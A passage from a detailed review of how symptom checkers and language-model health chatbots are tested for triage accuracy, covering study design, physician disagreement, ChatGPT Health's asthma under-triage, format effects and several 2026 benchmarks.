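| Self-care cases, average | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

Some of the variation in symptom checkers' scores reflects real differences in quality. The British health service's checker, NHS 111 online, did moderately or very well in every study that included it, and a checker called Mediktor did badly in several. But a single product's scores vary almost as much between studies. The checker Symptomate got 11.5% in one study and as much as 77.8% in another.

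The 11.5% comes from a 2020 study by Gilbert and colleagues, who sorted advice into six levels of care, while most other researchers used three. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time with six levels and 33% with three. A checker that advises care a day too early makes an error on a fine scale, but often not on a coarse one.

The 90.0% is for a checker called Doctorlink and comes from *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (Ceney, Tolond and colleagues, 2021). Its confidence interval is wide, and many of the study's 50 vignettes drew no triage advice. Scores depend heavily on how researchers treat missing answers. Suppose a checker answers only 20 of 50 vignettes and gets 18 right. It scores 90% if the evaluator ignores the other 30, as Schmieding and colleagues did with vignettes a checker could not triage, and 36% if the evaluator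 counts them as failures. Since a coach's silence amounts to advice to stay home, an evaluator of false reassurance should score missing answers rather than ignore them.

Results also depend on who enters the case. A checker may ask how long the pain has lasted when the vignette doesn't specify it. Kopka and Feufel report that clinicians tend to fill such gaps from experience, while laypeople guess or skip the question. Only two of the 19 studies mention hiding the right answer from the person entering the cases. The instructions in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* (2024) offer a partial remedy by having people enter only the symptoms in the vignette.

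The mix of cases also has a large effect on measured accuracy. With equal numbers of emergencies, non-emergencies and self-care cases, the averages in the table would give language models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 period an overall accuracy of 57%. In a population where 80% of users need only self-care, 19% need a clinician soon and 1% have an emergency, the same models would score 27%, because they almost never told anyone to stay at home. When Linzmayer and colleagues asked newer models to choose a triage level directly, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1 were right on 87% of the cases suited to monitoring at home.

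The narrow range for language models may therefore be less reassuring than it looks. Three of the studies of these models used the 45 vignettes or cases derived from them, so they tested similar models on similar cases. Kopka and colleagues also judged 17 of the 19 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, most often in case selection.

### What the SCARF framework asks for

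Kopka and Feufel wrote the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF) to replace the 2015 method. An evaluator first states what decision the tool should support and for whom, then samples cases that reflect what those people actually bring to it, preferably in their own words. Two panels of physicians rate the cases separately. Each panel discusses its disagreements, and the two panels then work towards a single answer. At least two people enter every case, following the same instructions and choosing "not sure" where the vignette lacks a detail.

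SCARF recommends scoring with three levels of care, with "see someone within a day" classed as non-emergency. Evaluators should check whether the results change if they class it differently. They report accuracy overall and for each level, how often the advice is safe (correct or too cautious), whether errors tend to be too cautious or not cautious enough, how many cases the tool can handle, and how much the advice varies between the people entering cases. A tool that does well should be tested with users, and then in a clinical trial.

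Two of the recommendations could hide false reassurance. The first is to pool results from several testers. If two people enter a case and are given emergency advice while a third is told to stay home, SCARF codes the result as "emergency". That fairly describes the tool's usual behaviour, but one of the three users got dangerous advice. An evaluator of a coach built on a language model has the same problem even with a single tester, since the model can answer the same message differently each time. It makes more sense to keep every answer and report how many were not urgent enough. Kopka and Feufel list variable output as an open question.

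Under SCARF, evaluators drop vignettes on which tools with high overall scores do no better than tools with low ones. A school exam question with this pattern is probably badly written, but a triage vignette with it may describe an emergency that looks harmless and that good tools miss, which is the kind of case evaluators most need. SCARF lets evaluators keep a case that every tool fails, provided that physicians can solve it, and the same exception should apply to these vignettes.

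SCARF also recommends at least 45 vignettes. Kopka and Feufel chose that number because one person can prepare and enter that many, and they note that no evidence exists on the best size. Forty-five vignettes are too few to measure missed emergencies. If 15 of them are emergencies, a tool that correctly identifies all 15 could still have a true miss rate of up to 22%, based on a 95% confidence interval. If the 45 cases were representative of people at home with symptoms, they might include no emergencies.

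### Cases from real life

In *Symptom checkers*, Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue that vignettes are useful for developing a tool but cannot confirm that it is accurate. They also object to recruiting patients in clinics and emergency departments, because those patients have already decided that they need care. In the study they propose, people at home record every episode of symptoms over a set period, whether or not they seek care. Researchers follow up each episode, and a panel of clinicians then decides what was wrong and what the person should have done.

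Measuring a symptom checker's accuracy on life-threatening problems is difficult because it requires a very large sample. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assume that 0.5% of the problems people bring to a symptom checker are acute and life-threatening. They calculate that estimating an accuracy of 90% on those problems to within about five percentage points takes 310 such episodes, which means recruiting 62,000 episodes in all. Two earlier studies that recruited from the general population had about 4,000 participants each, but the researchers checked the diagnosis or need for care of fewer than 200 participants in each study.

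A panel that knows how the illness ended can recognise a serious disease that nobody suspected at first, which gives it an advantage over one that reads only a vignette. However, knowing the outcome can also lead it to judge good advice unfairly. If the pregnant woman with a headache and spots before her eyes went to hospital and all her tests were normal, the coach would still have been right to send her, even though she did not have pre-eclampsia. The panel should therefore decide separately what the person should have done, given what she could have told the coach, and what turned out to be wrong with her.

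Records of real use can show whether test cases resemble what people ask, but they are a poor guide to what people need. *Use Characteristics and Triage Acuity of a Digital Symptom Checker* covers 26,646 assessments in a large health system. The checker directed 29% of users to high-acuity care, 51% to medium and 20% to low, and it told only 1% that they could safely manage at home. These figures describe the checker's advice, and checkers are often cautious. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues cite checkers that send about 85% of users to a professional. Even if half of all users needed a professional and such a checker referred every one of them, it would also refer 35 of every 50 who did not, a specificity of 30%.

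Past triage mistakes are another source of test cases. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used vignettes based on real patients whose incorrect triage had been reported to the authorities. The checker it tested was 91% accurate, and 94% of its advice was safe. Such cases are a good source of emergencies that people have already mistaken for something milder, but they include only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

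### Verily's validation

The American health technology company Verily has published an unusually complete test of its Personal Health Assistant chatbot. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, 2026) describes how the company locked one version of the assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and set error limits before analysing the results. Every author worked for Verily and held equity in it, but the paper reports that the product failed on two of its three measures.

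The researchers started from a handbook of telephone protocols that nurses use to advise callers. They broke the protocols into templates for particular symptoms and levels of urgency, then used a language model to fill these in with patients of different ages, backgrounds and medical histories. This produced 800 synthetic cases. Under the protocols, 400 were urgent, 300 were non-urgent and 100 were suitable for self-care. An independent physician checked 200 of the cases for contradictions and for wording that gave away the answer.

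A second program then played each patient, talking to the assistant. It had the whole vignette but revealed details only as they came up in conversation, so the assistant could fail by not asking for them. The assistant also received a medical record for each patient, including recent diagnoses, laboratory results and a visit within the past 12 months.

Five physicians were assigned to each case, all specialists in emergency or internal medicine with at least eight years' experience in the United States. They read the vignette, the conversation and the record, but not the assistant's advice, and independently chose a level of care. Because they saw the whole vignette, they could base the reference answer on facts the assistant had failed to draw out. This is the right way to measure false reassurance, because a patient with a danger sign is in danger even if the assistant never asks about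 it.

The level with the most votes became the reference answer. If two levels tied, the higher one won, so two votes for urgent care, two for non-urgent care and one for self-care made the case urgent. Every case had at least three usable ratings. After removing 26 near-duplicates and two patients under 18, the researchers had 772 cases:

| Reference answer | Advice: immediate care | Advice: non-urgent follow-up | Advice: self-care | Cases |
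|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 378 | 27 | 1 | 406 |
| Non-urgent | 17 | 232 | 56 | 305 |
| Self-care | 0 | 23 | 36 | 59 |
| Physicians could not decide | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The limits and results were as follows. To pass, the whole 95% confidence interval had to lie below the limit.

| Measure | Errors | Rate | 95% interval | Limit | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent under-triage | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | 4.6–9.8% | 5% | No |
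| Non-urgent under-triage | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | 14.2–23.2% | 15% | No |
| Over-triage | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | 8.0–14.7% | 30% | Yes |

The rule about the interval makes the test stricter than the limits suggest. Missing 20 of the 406 urgent cases would have put the under-triage rate just below 5%, but the assistant would have needed 11 or fewer misses to pass. The rule is sensible because it prevents a small test from passing on a lucky result. Verily based the 5% limit partly on guidance for trauma care because there was no standard for remote advice.

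The assistant recommended home care in only one urgent case, so severe under-triage was rare. But the top triage level covers both urgent care clinics and emergency departments, so the table doesn't show whether the assistant ever sent a patient with a heart attack to a walk-in clinic. The overall over-triage rate combines 5.6% for non-urgent cases with 39% for self-care cases, and most ordinary users are closer to the self-care group.

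For every patient it did not send to immediate care, the assistant described when to seek help if their condition got worse. Physicians who then saw this advice agreed with it in 93.9% of their ratings. That figure covers all 377 such patients, only 28 of whom were urgent cases the assistant had missed. An evaluator of false reassurance would want the ratings for those 28, because a good warning might still lead them to seek care.

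The physicians placed only 59 cases in self-care. The nurse protocols had put 100 there, and the researchers removed only 28 cases in total, so at least some patients whom the protocols would keep at home were classed as needing a clinician. The tie rule may account for part of this difference, and physicians judging a written case may also be more cautious than a nurse on the telephone. Whatever the reason, a system that followed the protocols perfectly would have some of its advice marked as under-triage.

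### When physicians disagree

Patwardhan reran the analysis with ties going to the lower level of care. Urgent under-triage fell from 6.9% to 5.6%, non-urgent under-triage barely changed, at 18.1%, and over-triage rose to 13.8%. The verdicts stayed the same, so the tie rule did not cause the assistant's failure. However, thirteen cases had been classed as urgent only because a tie had gone to the higher level of care, and the assistant had advised less than immediate care in six of them.

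Restricting the analysis to cases on which all the physicians agreed made a far larger difference. The assistant under-triaged 3 of 312 urgent cases (1.0%) and 4.3% of the non-urgent cases, and over-triaged 1.0%. The assistant looks safe on those figures.

An evaluator could argue for using this subset alone. If three of five physicians would send a patient to hospital and two would not, marking a chatbot wrong for agreeing with the two treats a difference of opinion as an error. This is a fair objection to reading 6.9% as the share of patients put in danger.

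But dropping the disputed cases hides most of the risk. The 94 disputed urgent cases contained 25 of the 28 misses, a miss rate of about 27%. The largest group of physicians would have sent these patients for immediate care, and their illness is not milder because two colleagues were less worried. These patients probably also need advice the most, since someone with crushing chest pain and a numb arm has less reason to ask a chatbot whether to wait for care.

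Leaving out disputed cases also changes the case mix. The physicians agreed unanimously on 77% of the urgent cases, 30% of the non-urgent cases and only five of the 59 self-care cases. A test set built from unanimous cases contains almost no patients who can safely stay home, so it can hardly measure unnecessary referrals.

Using a single physician instead of a panel doesn't solve the problem. When Patwardhan compared the assistant with each reviewer separately, urgent under-triage ranged from 0% to 16% and non-urgent under-triage from 0% to 41%. A company that used one physician's answers could pass or fail the same product depending on which physician it picked.

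For AcuityBench, Linzmayer and colleagues had five emergency physicians, from a group of 20, rate each of 667 cases that did not come with a usable answer. The physicians could choose one of four levels or a boundary between two neighbouring levels, and the middle rating became the reference answer. The researchers measured disagreement by squaring the number of levels between each pair of ratings for a case and averaging the results. They called the case ambiguous if the average was above 0.75.

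Suppose three physicians choose "within 24–48 hours" and two choose "emergency department now". Six of the ten pairs of physicians differ by one level, so the average squared difference is 0.6 and the case counts as a consensus. A model that answers "emergency" is then scored as over-triaging, even though two of the five physicians agree with it. If instead four physicians choose "within 24–48 hours" and one chooses home monitoring, four pairs differ by two levels, the average is 1.6, and the case counts as ambiguous. "Consensus" is much looser here than the unanimity in Verily's subset, so an evaluator needs to check the definition before comparing the two.

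By this measure, 217 of the 667 cases were ambiguous. The physicians' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.04 on these cases and 0.86 on the rest. Of the 217, 133 were messages that patients had posted to Reddit. More than a third of all the Reddit messages were ambiguous, so physicians seem to disagree often about cases described in real patients' own words. The headline accuracy figures for AcuityBench leave out the ambiguous cases and another 170 at a boundary between two levels.

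Language models' answers varied much less than physicians' on ambiguous cases. Linzmayer and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about every case five times each and pooled the answers. More than half of the pooled answers fell on a single level in 91.2% of the ambiguous cases, while the physicians reached comparable agreement in only 8.3%. The models recommended more urgent care than the physicians, by about a third of a level on average. That is the safer direction, but a person who gets the same firm answer five times cannot tell from this that five doctors would have disagreed.

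An evaluator who uses a strong model to settle disputes may lose some true emergencies from the reference answers. Linzmayer and colleagues used GPT-5.4 this way, then had an independent emergency physician review 20 of the most disputed cases. The physician agreed with the model's answer in 10 and with the original panel's middle rating in only six. But the researchers also tested the model on 20 emergencies on which the physicians had agreed completely, presenting them with invented ratings that suggested disagreement. GPT-5.4 kept 14 as emergencies, lowered five to care within 24–48 hours and lowered one to care at home.

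In the review, the physician rated GPT-5.4's account of what the disagreement was about at least 4 out of 5 in all 20 cases, even when the two chose different answers. In one case, a person had pupils of unequal size after a blow to the head. Both the physician and the model noted that it mattered whether the difference was new, but the physician chose the emergency department and the model chose home. In another, the question was whether a bat could have touched someone who passed through a doorway near it.

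Some disputes arise because the vignette leaves out a fact that the patient could supply, and in those cases the coach should ask for it. An evaluator could give the simulated patient the missing fact, write one version in which the pupils have always been unequal and another in which they have not, and check whether the coach asks and then gives different advice. Where physicians still disagree after reading all the facts, the evaluator can score the coach against their individual votes. If three of five chose emergency care and the coach advised an appointment this week, 60% of the panel would consider that advice not urgent enough. The average of this percentage over all the cases is the chance that a randomly chosen physician would find the coach falsely reassuring. The evaluator should still report agreed and disputed cases separately, because a coach that fails on agreed cases has a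 more basic problem.

### Cases that a coaching tool needs

None of these sets was designed to test danger signs that a patient mentions in passing, like the pregnant woman's headache. In the 45 vignettes and in Verily's cases, the symptom is the reason for the conversation. Some of Verily's cases come closer because their urgency becomes clear only under questioning, but the patient still opens with a complaint.

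An evaluator can test whether the coach catches symptoms mentioned in passing by adapting existing emergency vignettes with settled answers. For each vignette, laypeople write two messages, one that asks about the symptom directly and one that mentions it halfway through a question about something else. The difference in under-triage between the two versions measures how much the coach depends on being asked about the symptom directly. Each pair also needs a matching harmless case, such as the same snack question from a woman with a mild headache after a bad night. Otherwise, a coach that sends everyone with a headache to hospital will score perfectly.

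Textbook vignettes also tend to leave out patients who seek care late. They usually describe an illness at a recognisable stage, in someone who presumably has a doctor. Suppose a man asks a coach for advice on walking for exercise and mentions that he has had a sore on his foot for a month. He has been thirsty all summer and has never been tested for diabetes. The right answer would be different for a patient with well-controlled diabetes whose sore began a few days ago. Test cases need to vary in how long patients have delayed care and whether they have untreated illnesses, just as they vary in age and sex.

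Every simulated patient used to test Verily's assistant had a record that included a recent visit. Patwardhan warns that this may have made the results look better than they would be for people who have not seen a physician in a year. The obvious check is to run each case twice, with the record and with an empty one, and report under-triage for both.

Deciding the right answers for these cases may also require different judges. Kopka and Feufel expect it to be hard to set a reliable answer for atypical presentations. In the AcuityBench panel, 17 of the 20 physicians worked in urban emergency departments. They could reasonably assume that patients can follow the advice to "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". But if a patient's nearest clinic opens only every other Thursday, the safe advice may be to go to hospital today. A panel for underserved patients should include clinicians who work where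 those patients live, and its members should know how far away each level of care is.

Test sets may be missing the messages most like those underserved patients send. Before the physicians rated anything, Linzmayer and colleagues removed 76 cases. Some were too vague to judge, such as one that said only that an infant had been crying for two hours. Eight were in Spanish or French, for which they had no annotator. Removing these cases was reasonable for a benchmark that needs one right answer per case. But a coach will still receive such messages, and an evaluator can score whether it asks, in the mother's language, how old the infant is and whether she is feeding.

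## What tests of chatbots found, and how the test format changed the result

A chatbot can score differently on the same test case depending on the test format. An evaluator can make the chatbot pick one letter from a list, let it write freely, have a program play the patient, or give the chatbot to real people and record what they decide. Results conflict across these formats, most visibly for ChatGPT Health and its 51.6% under-triage rate for emergencies.

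### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it two to four days later, when it ran on a GPT-5-mini reasoning model. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, making 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings or laboratory results. Three physicians independently chose a level of care for each vignette and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Half of the vignettes had a single right answer, and for the other half the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

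Each vignette had 16 variants, which produced 960 replies in total. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care.

The prompt resembled an exam question. The imaginary patient asked how urgently to act and told the chatbot to use only the information in the message. It had to give an explanation of at most 150 words, one letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now), and a confidence percentage. If it would normally ask questions, it still had to choose a letter. These are the results for the vignettes with a single right answer:

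| Reference answer | Vignettes | Replies | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health over-triaged 64.8% of home-care cases overall, but the rate was 34.4% when the message included test results and vital signs and 95.3% when it did not. People at home rarely have test results, so the higher figure is probably closer to ordinary use. However, that figure comes from only four complaints: a sore throat, palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and rectal bleeding in a young adult. The chatbot over-triaged the rectal bleeding in 31 of 32 replies, though many doctors would not object to an appointment for that.

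The chatbot over-triaged patients who needed a doctor within 24–48 hours in 35 of 160 replies. The only level above theirs is the emergency room, so Healthcare Brew (2026) was wrong to report that the chatbot sent no patient without an emergency there, though this may be true of the home-care cases. Twenty-two of the 35 replies concerned Bell's palsy, a sudden facial weakness that a person at home cannot easily tell from a stroke. Going to hospital seems the right choice for that patient, even though it counts as an error.

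### The four vignettes behind the 51.6%

The emergency figure comes from 33 wrong replies out of 64, and the 64 replies come from four vignettes. These describe just two patients, each with and without measurements:

| Emergency | Version | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | With measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With measurements | 5 of 16 |
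| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the version with measurements, low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide show that the patient's breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health mentioned the warning signs but then offset them with reassuring ones, such as the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

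Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, mostly in people with type 1 diabetes. ChatGPT Health did better on this condition without the laboratory results. When given the results, it sometimes recognised the condition but called it early or mild, and cited normal potassium and kidney values as reassuring.

All 33 wrong replies advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Each was one level too low, so none counts as severe under-triage. They still meet the definition of false reassurance, because someone whose breathing may soon fail could conclude that it is safe to wait a day or two.

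Before publication, a peer reviewer pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already added four textbook emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 replies right. They ran these added tests on January 27, possibly on a newer version of the product. Across all six conditions, weighted equally, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the emergency in 33 of 192 replies, or 17%. The rate was 88% for asthma and 3% for the other five conditions combined.

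The percentage therefore depends mainly on which emergencies the researchers chose. The same reviewer also noted that 16 replies to nearly the same message are far from 16 independent tests. The test is good evidence that ChatGPT Health handled this asthma attack badly in January 2026, but a good estimate of the share of emergencies the product misses would require many more conditions, with a few replies each.

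The textbook cases suggest that the product misses conditions that are emergencies because of how they are likely to progress, such as a worsening asthma attack, rather than those that are emergencies as soon as their signs appear, such as a stroke.

### Reassuring relatives, race, gender and access

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in vignettes with two acceptable answers, remarks by relatives or friends who played down the symptoms made the advice more likely to change from the patient's baseline version. It changed in 32 of 240 replies with such a remark and in 8 of 240 without one. The reported odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which is higher than this fourfold difference because the statistical model compares replies to the same vignette with each other.

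In most cases, this effect did not lead to dangerous advice. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 replies to these vignettes fell below the lower acceptable level. In vignettes that had a single right answer and a patient who needed a doctor within 48 hours or an emergency department, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 15 of 112 replies with the remark and 20 of 112 without it. The odds ratio is therefore evidence that the remark influenced borderline cases, but not that it caused the missed emergencies.

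Race, gender and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect. For the same urgent vignettes, the under-triage counts were:

| Variant | Under-triaged with it | Under-triaged without it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patient | 19 of 112 | 16 of 112 | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) |
| Woman | 19 of 112 | 16 of 112 | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) |
| Obstacle to care | 16 of 112 | 19 of 112 | 0.51 (0.13–1.95) |

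These results do not show that the chatbot treats people equally. The interval for race is compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the same point in their replies to reviewers. Almost all the errors (33 of 35) came from the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, and ChatGPT Health got the asthma case wrong so consistently that changing the patient's race or gender could hardly have added errors. A useful test for bias needs cases that the chatbot gets right only some of the time.

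Another finding does not depend on the letters. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a link to a suicide crisis line, but the banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts that the researchers tested. In one vignette, it appeared in all 16 replies when the message contained only symptoms and in none when the message also contained normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on whether someone with suicidal thoughts needs help that night.

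### Forced choice against free text

OpenAI objected to the test's format. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go and gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that OpenAI had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that few users had access to it while the company worked on its safety.

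A peer reviewer had raised a similar concern and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely, then sorting its replies into the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the forced choice was reproducible and less open to interpretation afterwards, but they listed it as a limitation. They had used one template and tested no other wording. They also argued that their vignettes were tidier and more complete than real messages, so error rates in real use were probably at least as high as those they measured.

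Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran two studies of the effect of format. In the first, they wrote 17 scenarios of their own with the help of language models and tried them on five models. On average, the models were right 63.6% of the time under the exam-style prompt and 70.1% of the time when they answered patient-style messages freely. The largest difference came from one asthma case, which they ran 25 times per model in each format with the same clinical content:

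| Model | Emergency care advised, forced letter | Emergency care advised, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Three of the five models would look dangerous in one format and faultless in the other. But this was a single case, and it differed from the one Ramaswamy and colleagues used.

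The second study used the 60 original vignettes, without the variations in race, gender, relatives' remarks or access. The researchers tested six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also rewrote each vignette as a patient might phrase it, keeping every fact. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the urgency or the content. Pooled across the six models, the results were:

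| Message | Reply | Acceptable level, all vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original, exam instructions removed | Free text | 80.6% | not reported |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style | Forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Here free text made the models look worse. The format can make results look better or worse depending on the case, so an evaluator cannot estimate what patients would read by adding a fixed correction to a forced-choice score.

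The 50% also depends on a scoring rule. In all these free-text errors, the model advised same-day care. The scale has no such level, so the scorers had to choose between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", and they chose "within 24–48 hours". If they had counted same-day care as soon enough, under-triage in free text would have been zero. Neither rule suits every patient. Someone who reads the advice at ten in the morning near a walk-in clinic can follow it safely, but someone who reads it at nine in the evening, two hours from a hospital, may take it to mean tomorrow. An evaluator should add a "today" level to the scale, then decide for each case whether today is soon enough.

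60% of the free-text answers told the patient to check or report something and made the urgency depend on the answer. A test that ends after one chatbot reply cannot score what would have happened next.

Some failures on the original vignettes carried over to the newer models. With the original forced-choice prompt, the six models got the symptoms-only asthma case wrong in 8 of 12 attempts and made no errors on the other emergency vignettes. Of the four emergencies in these baseline versions, ChatGPT Health had missed only the asthma case with measurements.

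Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested two of the older models on all 16 variants of the symptoms-only emergencies, again with the original prompt. GPT-5.2 advised emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 advised it in 13 of 16 replies when nobody had played the symptoms down, and in 3 of 16 when someone had. So a relative's reassurance, which had no clear effect on ChatGPT Health in emergencies, may strongly affect another model. The sample is small, with one reply per variant, but the drop is large enough to justify including such remarks in any test of a coach. Patients can also play down their own symptoms, as the pregnant woman did when she put her headache down to the heat.

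The second study also bears on whether the original error rates were a lower bound. With forced letters, the models did slightly better on the patient-style rewrites, so the wording alone did not lower their scores. But the rewrites kept every fact, and real patients leave things out. The first study included pared-down messages with less information. With a forced letter, the five models were right on 61.2% of these, against 66.1% of the fuller patient-style messages. In free text, the figures were 68.1% and 72.0%. Overall, the models gave slightly worse advice on the incomplete messages, but not in every case. With a forced letter, they recognised the asthma emergency in all 25 attempts with the pared-down message and in 12 of 25 with the fuller one.

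The format studies have several limitations. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia. They ran general models without the product's own instructions, so their results cannot show what its users would have read. In the second study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the free-text replies into levels, and both were also among the models under test. They disagreed on 11.5% of the replies to patient-style messages. When a physician on the team labelled a deliberately difficult sample, the physician's label matched both models' labels in only 4 of 23 replies. The team re-examined 15 replies by asking the physician only what each reply literally recommended, and the physician agreed with at least one of the models on all 15. Most of the disagreement was about what the right advice would have been.

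Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the headline rate depends on the output format and on how scorers convert prose answers into triage levels. That is fair for the emergency figures, but it doesn't show that the asthma failure was an artefact of format or scoring. A product can falsely reassure a patient whether it answers with a single letter or a paragraph.

### Messages from real patients

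Vignettes leave out much of what makes real messages hard to judge. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, used 300 questions that people had sent to an online doctor service. Models had to assign each one to self-care, a routine visit, a clinician's review within 24–48 hours, or emergency care. "Few-shot" means that the prompt included worked examples, here up to 12. The results for the 26 emergencies were:

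| Model and number of examples | Emergencies assigned to emergency care |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 12 | 17 of 26 (65%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, 12 | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 12 | 11 of 26 (42%) |

None of the four made an error of two or more levels. For every emergency they missed, they therefore recommended seeing a clinician within 24–48 hours, the same error that ChatGPT Health made with asthma. Zhou and Li give a confidence interval of 0 to 0 for these severe errors because their method resamples the observed cases, which included none. With only 26 emergencies, the true rate could still be as high as 13%.

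Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score across the four categories, but GPT-4o-mini had the lowest overall under-triage rate, at 5.3%. GPT-4o-mini also gave at least urgent priority to 98% of the people who needed it, so a clinic that wants to avoid missed cases might prefer that model.

Adding worked examples to the prompt also changed the scores. On a score that weights the four categories equally, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.374 with no examples to 0.475 with 12. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 0.375 to 0.351 with four examples, then rose to 0.464 with 12. Patients who open a chat window don't get these examples, so a test that includes them doesn't measure the model as patients use it.

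The study's main weakness is its reference answers, which no clinician checked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed them, and two researchers revised 38% of them. Zhou and Li also tried using agreement between two models to decide which answers were safe to accept. When both models chose urgent review, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Agreement is a weak safeguard because two models can easily make the same mistake.

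*CARE-Bench* tests whether a model asks for information before it gives advice. Its 500 cases, built from medical conversations and patient questions, reveal what the patient knows in up to three stages. At each stage, the model replies in its own words, and GPT-5.5 classifies the reply as asking for information, advising self-care, advising non-urgent care or advising urgent care. Without special instructions, the eleven models tested scored between 31.2 and 50.4 out of 100 on a measure that weights the four actions equally. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the range to 46.9–63.4.

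Even with that instruction, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where they should have. They often recommended care too early instead, which sends people to clinics for complaints that one question could have settled. It can also falsely reassure patients if the model recommends a routine visit before asking about the symptom that would make the case urgent.

In one example, a user writes only that they feel dizzy. ChatGPT-5.5 advises sitting down and drinking water, lists reasons to call an ambulance, offers common harmless causes, and only at the end asks the questions that would tell an emergency from a harmless cause. Each part is reasonable, but a dizzy person may not read as far as the questions.

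*CARE-Bench* also has weaknesses. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the replies, and the people who checked the cases were a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee. The model being tested receives the patient's information so far but not its own earlier replies, so it never has to use the answer to a question it chose to ask.

### Interviewing simulated patients

*ELICITED* tests whether a model asks the right questions by having a second model answer them. It uses records from 4,041 emergency department visits. The first model plays the triage nurse and is given basic facts such as age and vital signs. The second plays the patient and is given the complaint, pain level, medications and medical history. The nurse can ask ten questions, and a checking program counts a fact only if it appears in the patient's record and the patient has disclosed it.

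This benchmark includes the newest models in these tests, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, both from mid-2026. After two questions, all eleven models had collected 19–20% of the facts the patient could have given them. After ten, every model was still missing about a third of the facts or more. GPT-5.6 had collected 66.1% and Claude Fable 5 63.9%. Three much smaller models did slightly better, and GLM-4.7-Flash was highest at 68.0%.

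Many of those facts would not have changed how urgent a case was, and a nurse limited to ten questions should not try to learn them all. But the models collected only 43–57% of the facts about medical history and medications. These facts matter most for patients whose condition is more dangerous than it sounds, such as someone on blood thinners who has bumped their head.

In a second experiment, every model read the same finished conversation for each patient and chose one of the five levels on the hospital's urgency scale. GLM-4.7-Flash had questioned patients most thoroughly but under-triaged 62.1% of them, which shows that a model can ask good questions and still misjudge the answers. GPT-5.6 under-triaged 37.3%. Claude Fable 5 under-triaged 41.3%, even though it matched the recorded levels best overall.

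The patients were already in hospital, so under-triage in these percentages means a longer wait to see a doctor, not being sent home. The reference answers are the triage levels that hospital staff recorded, which also contain errors. *ELICITED* cites Sax and colleagues, who examined more than five million emergency visits and found that staff had mis-triaged 32.2% of them but under-triaged only 3.3%. If staff usually err towards urgency, a model that judges a patient correctly will often appear to under-triage.

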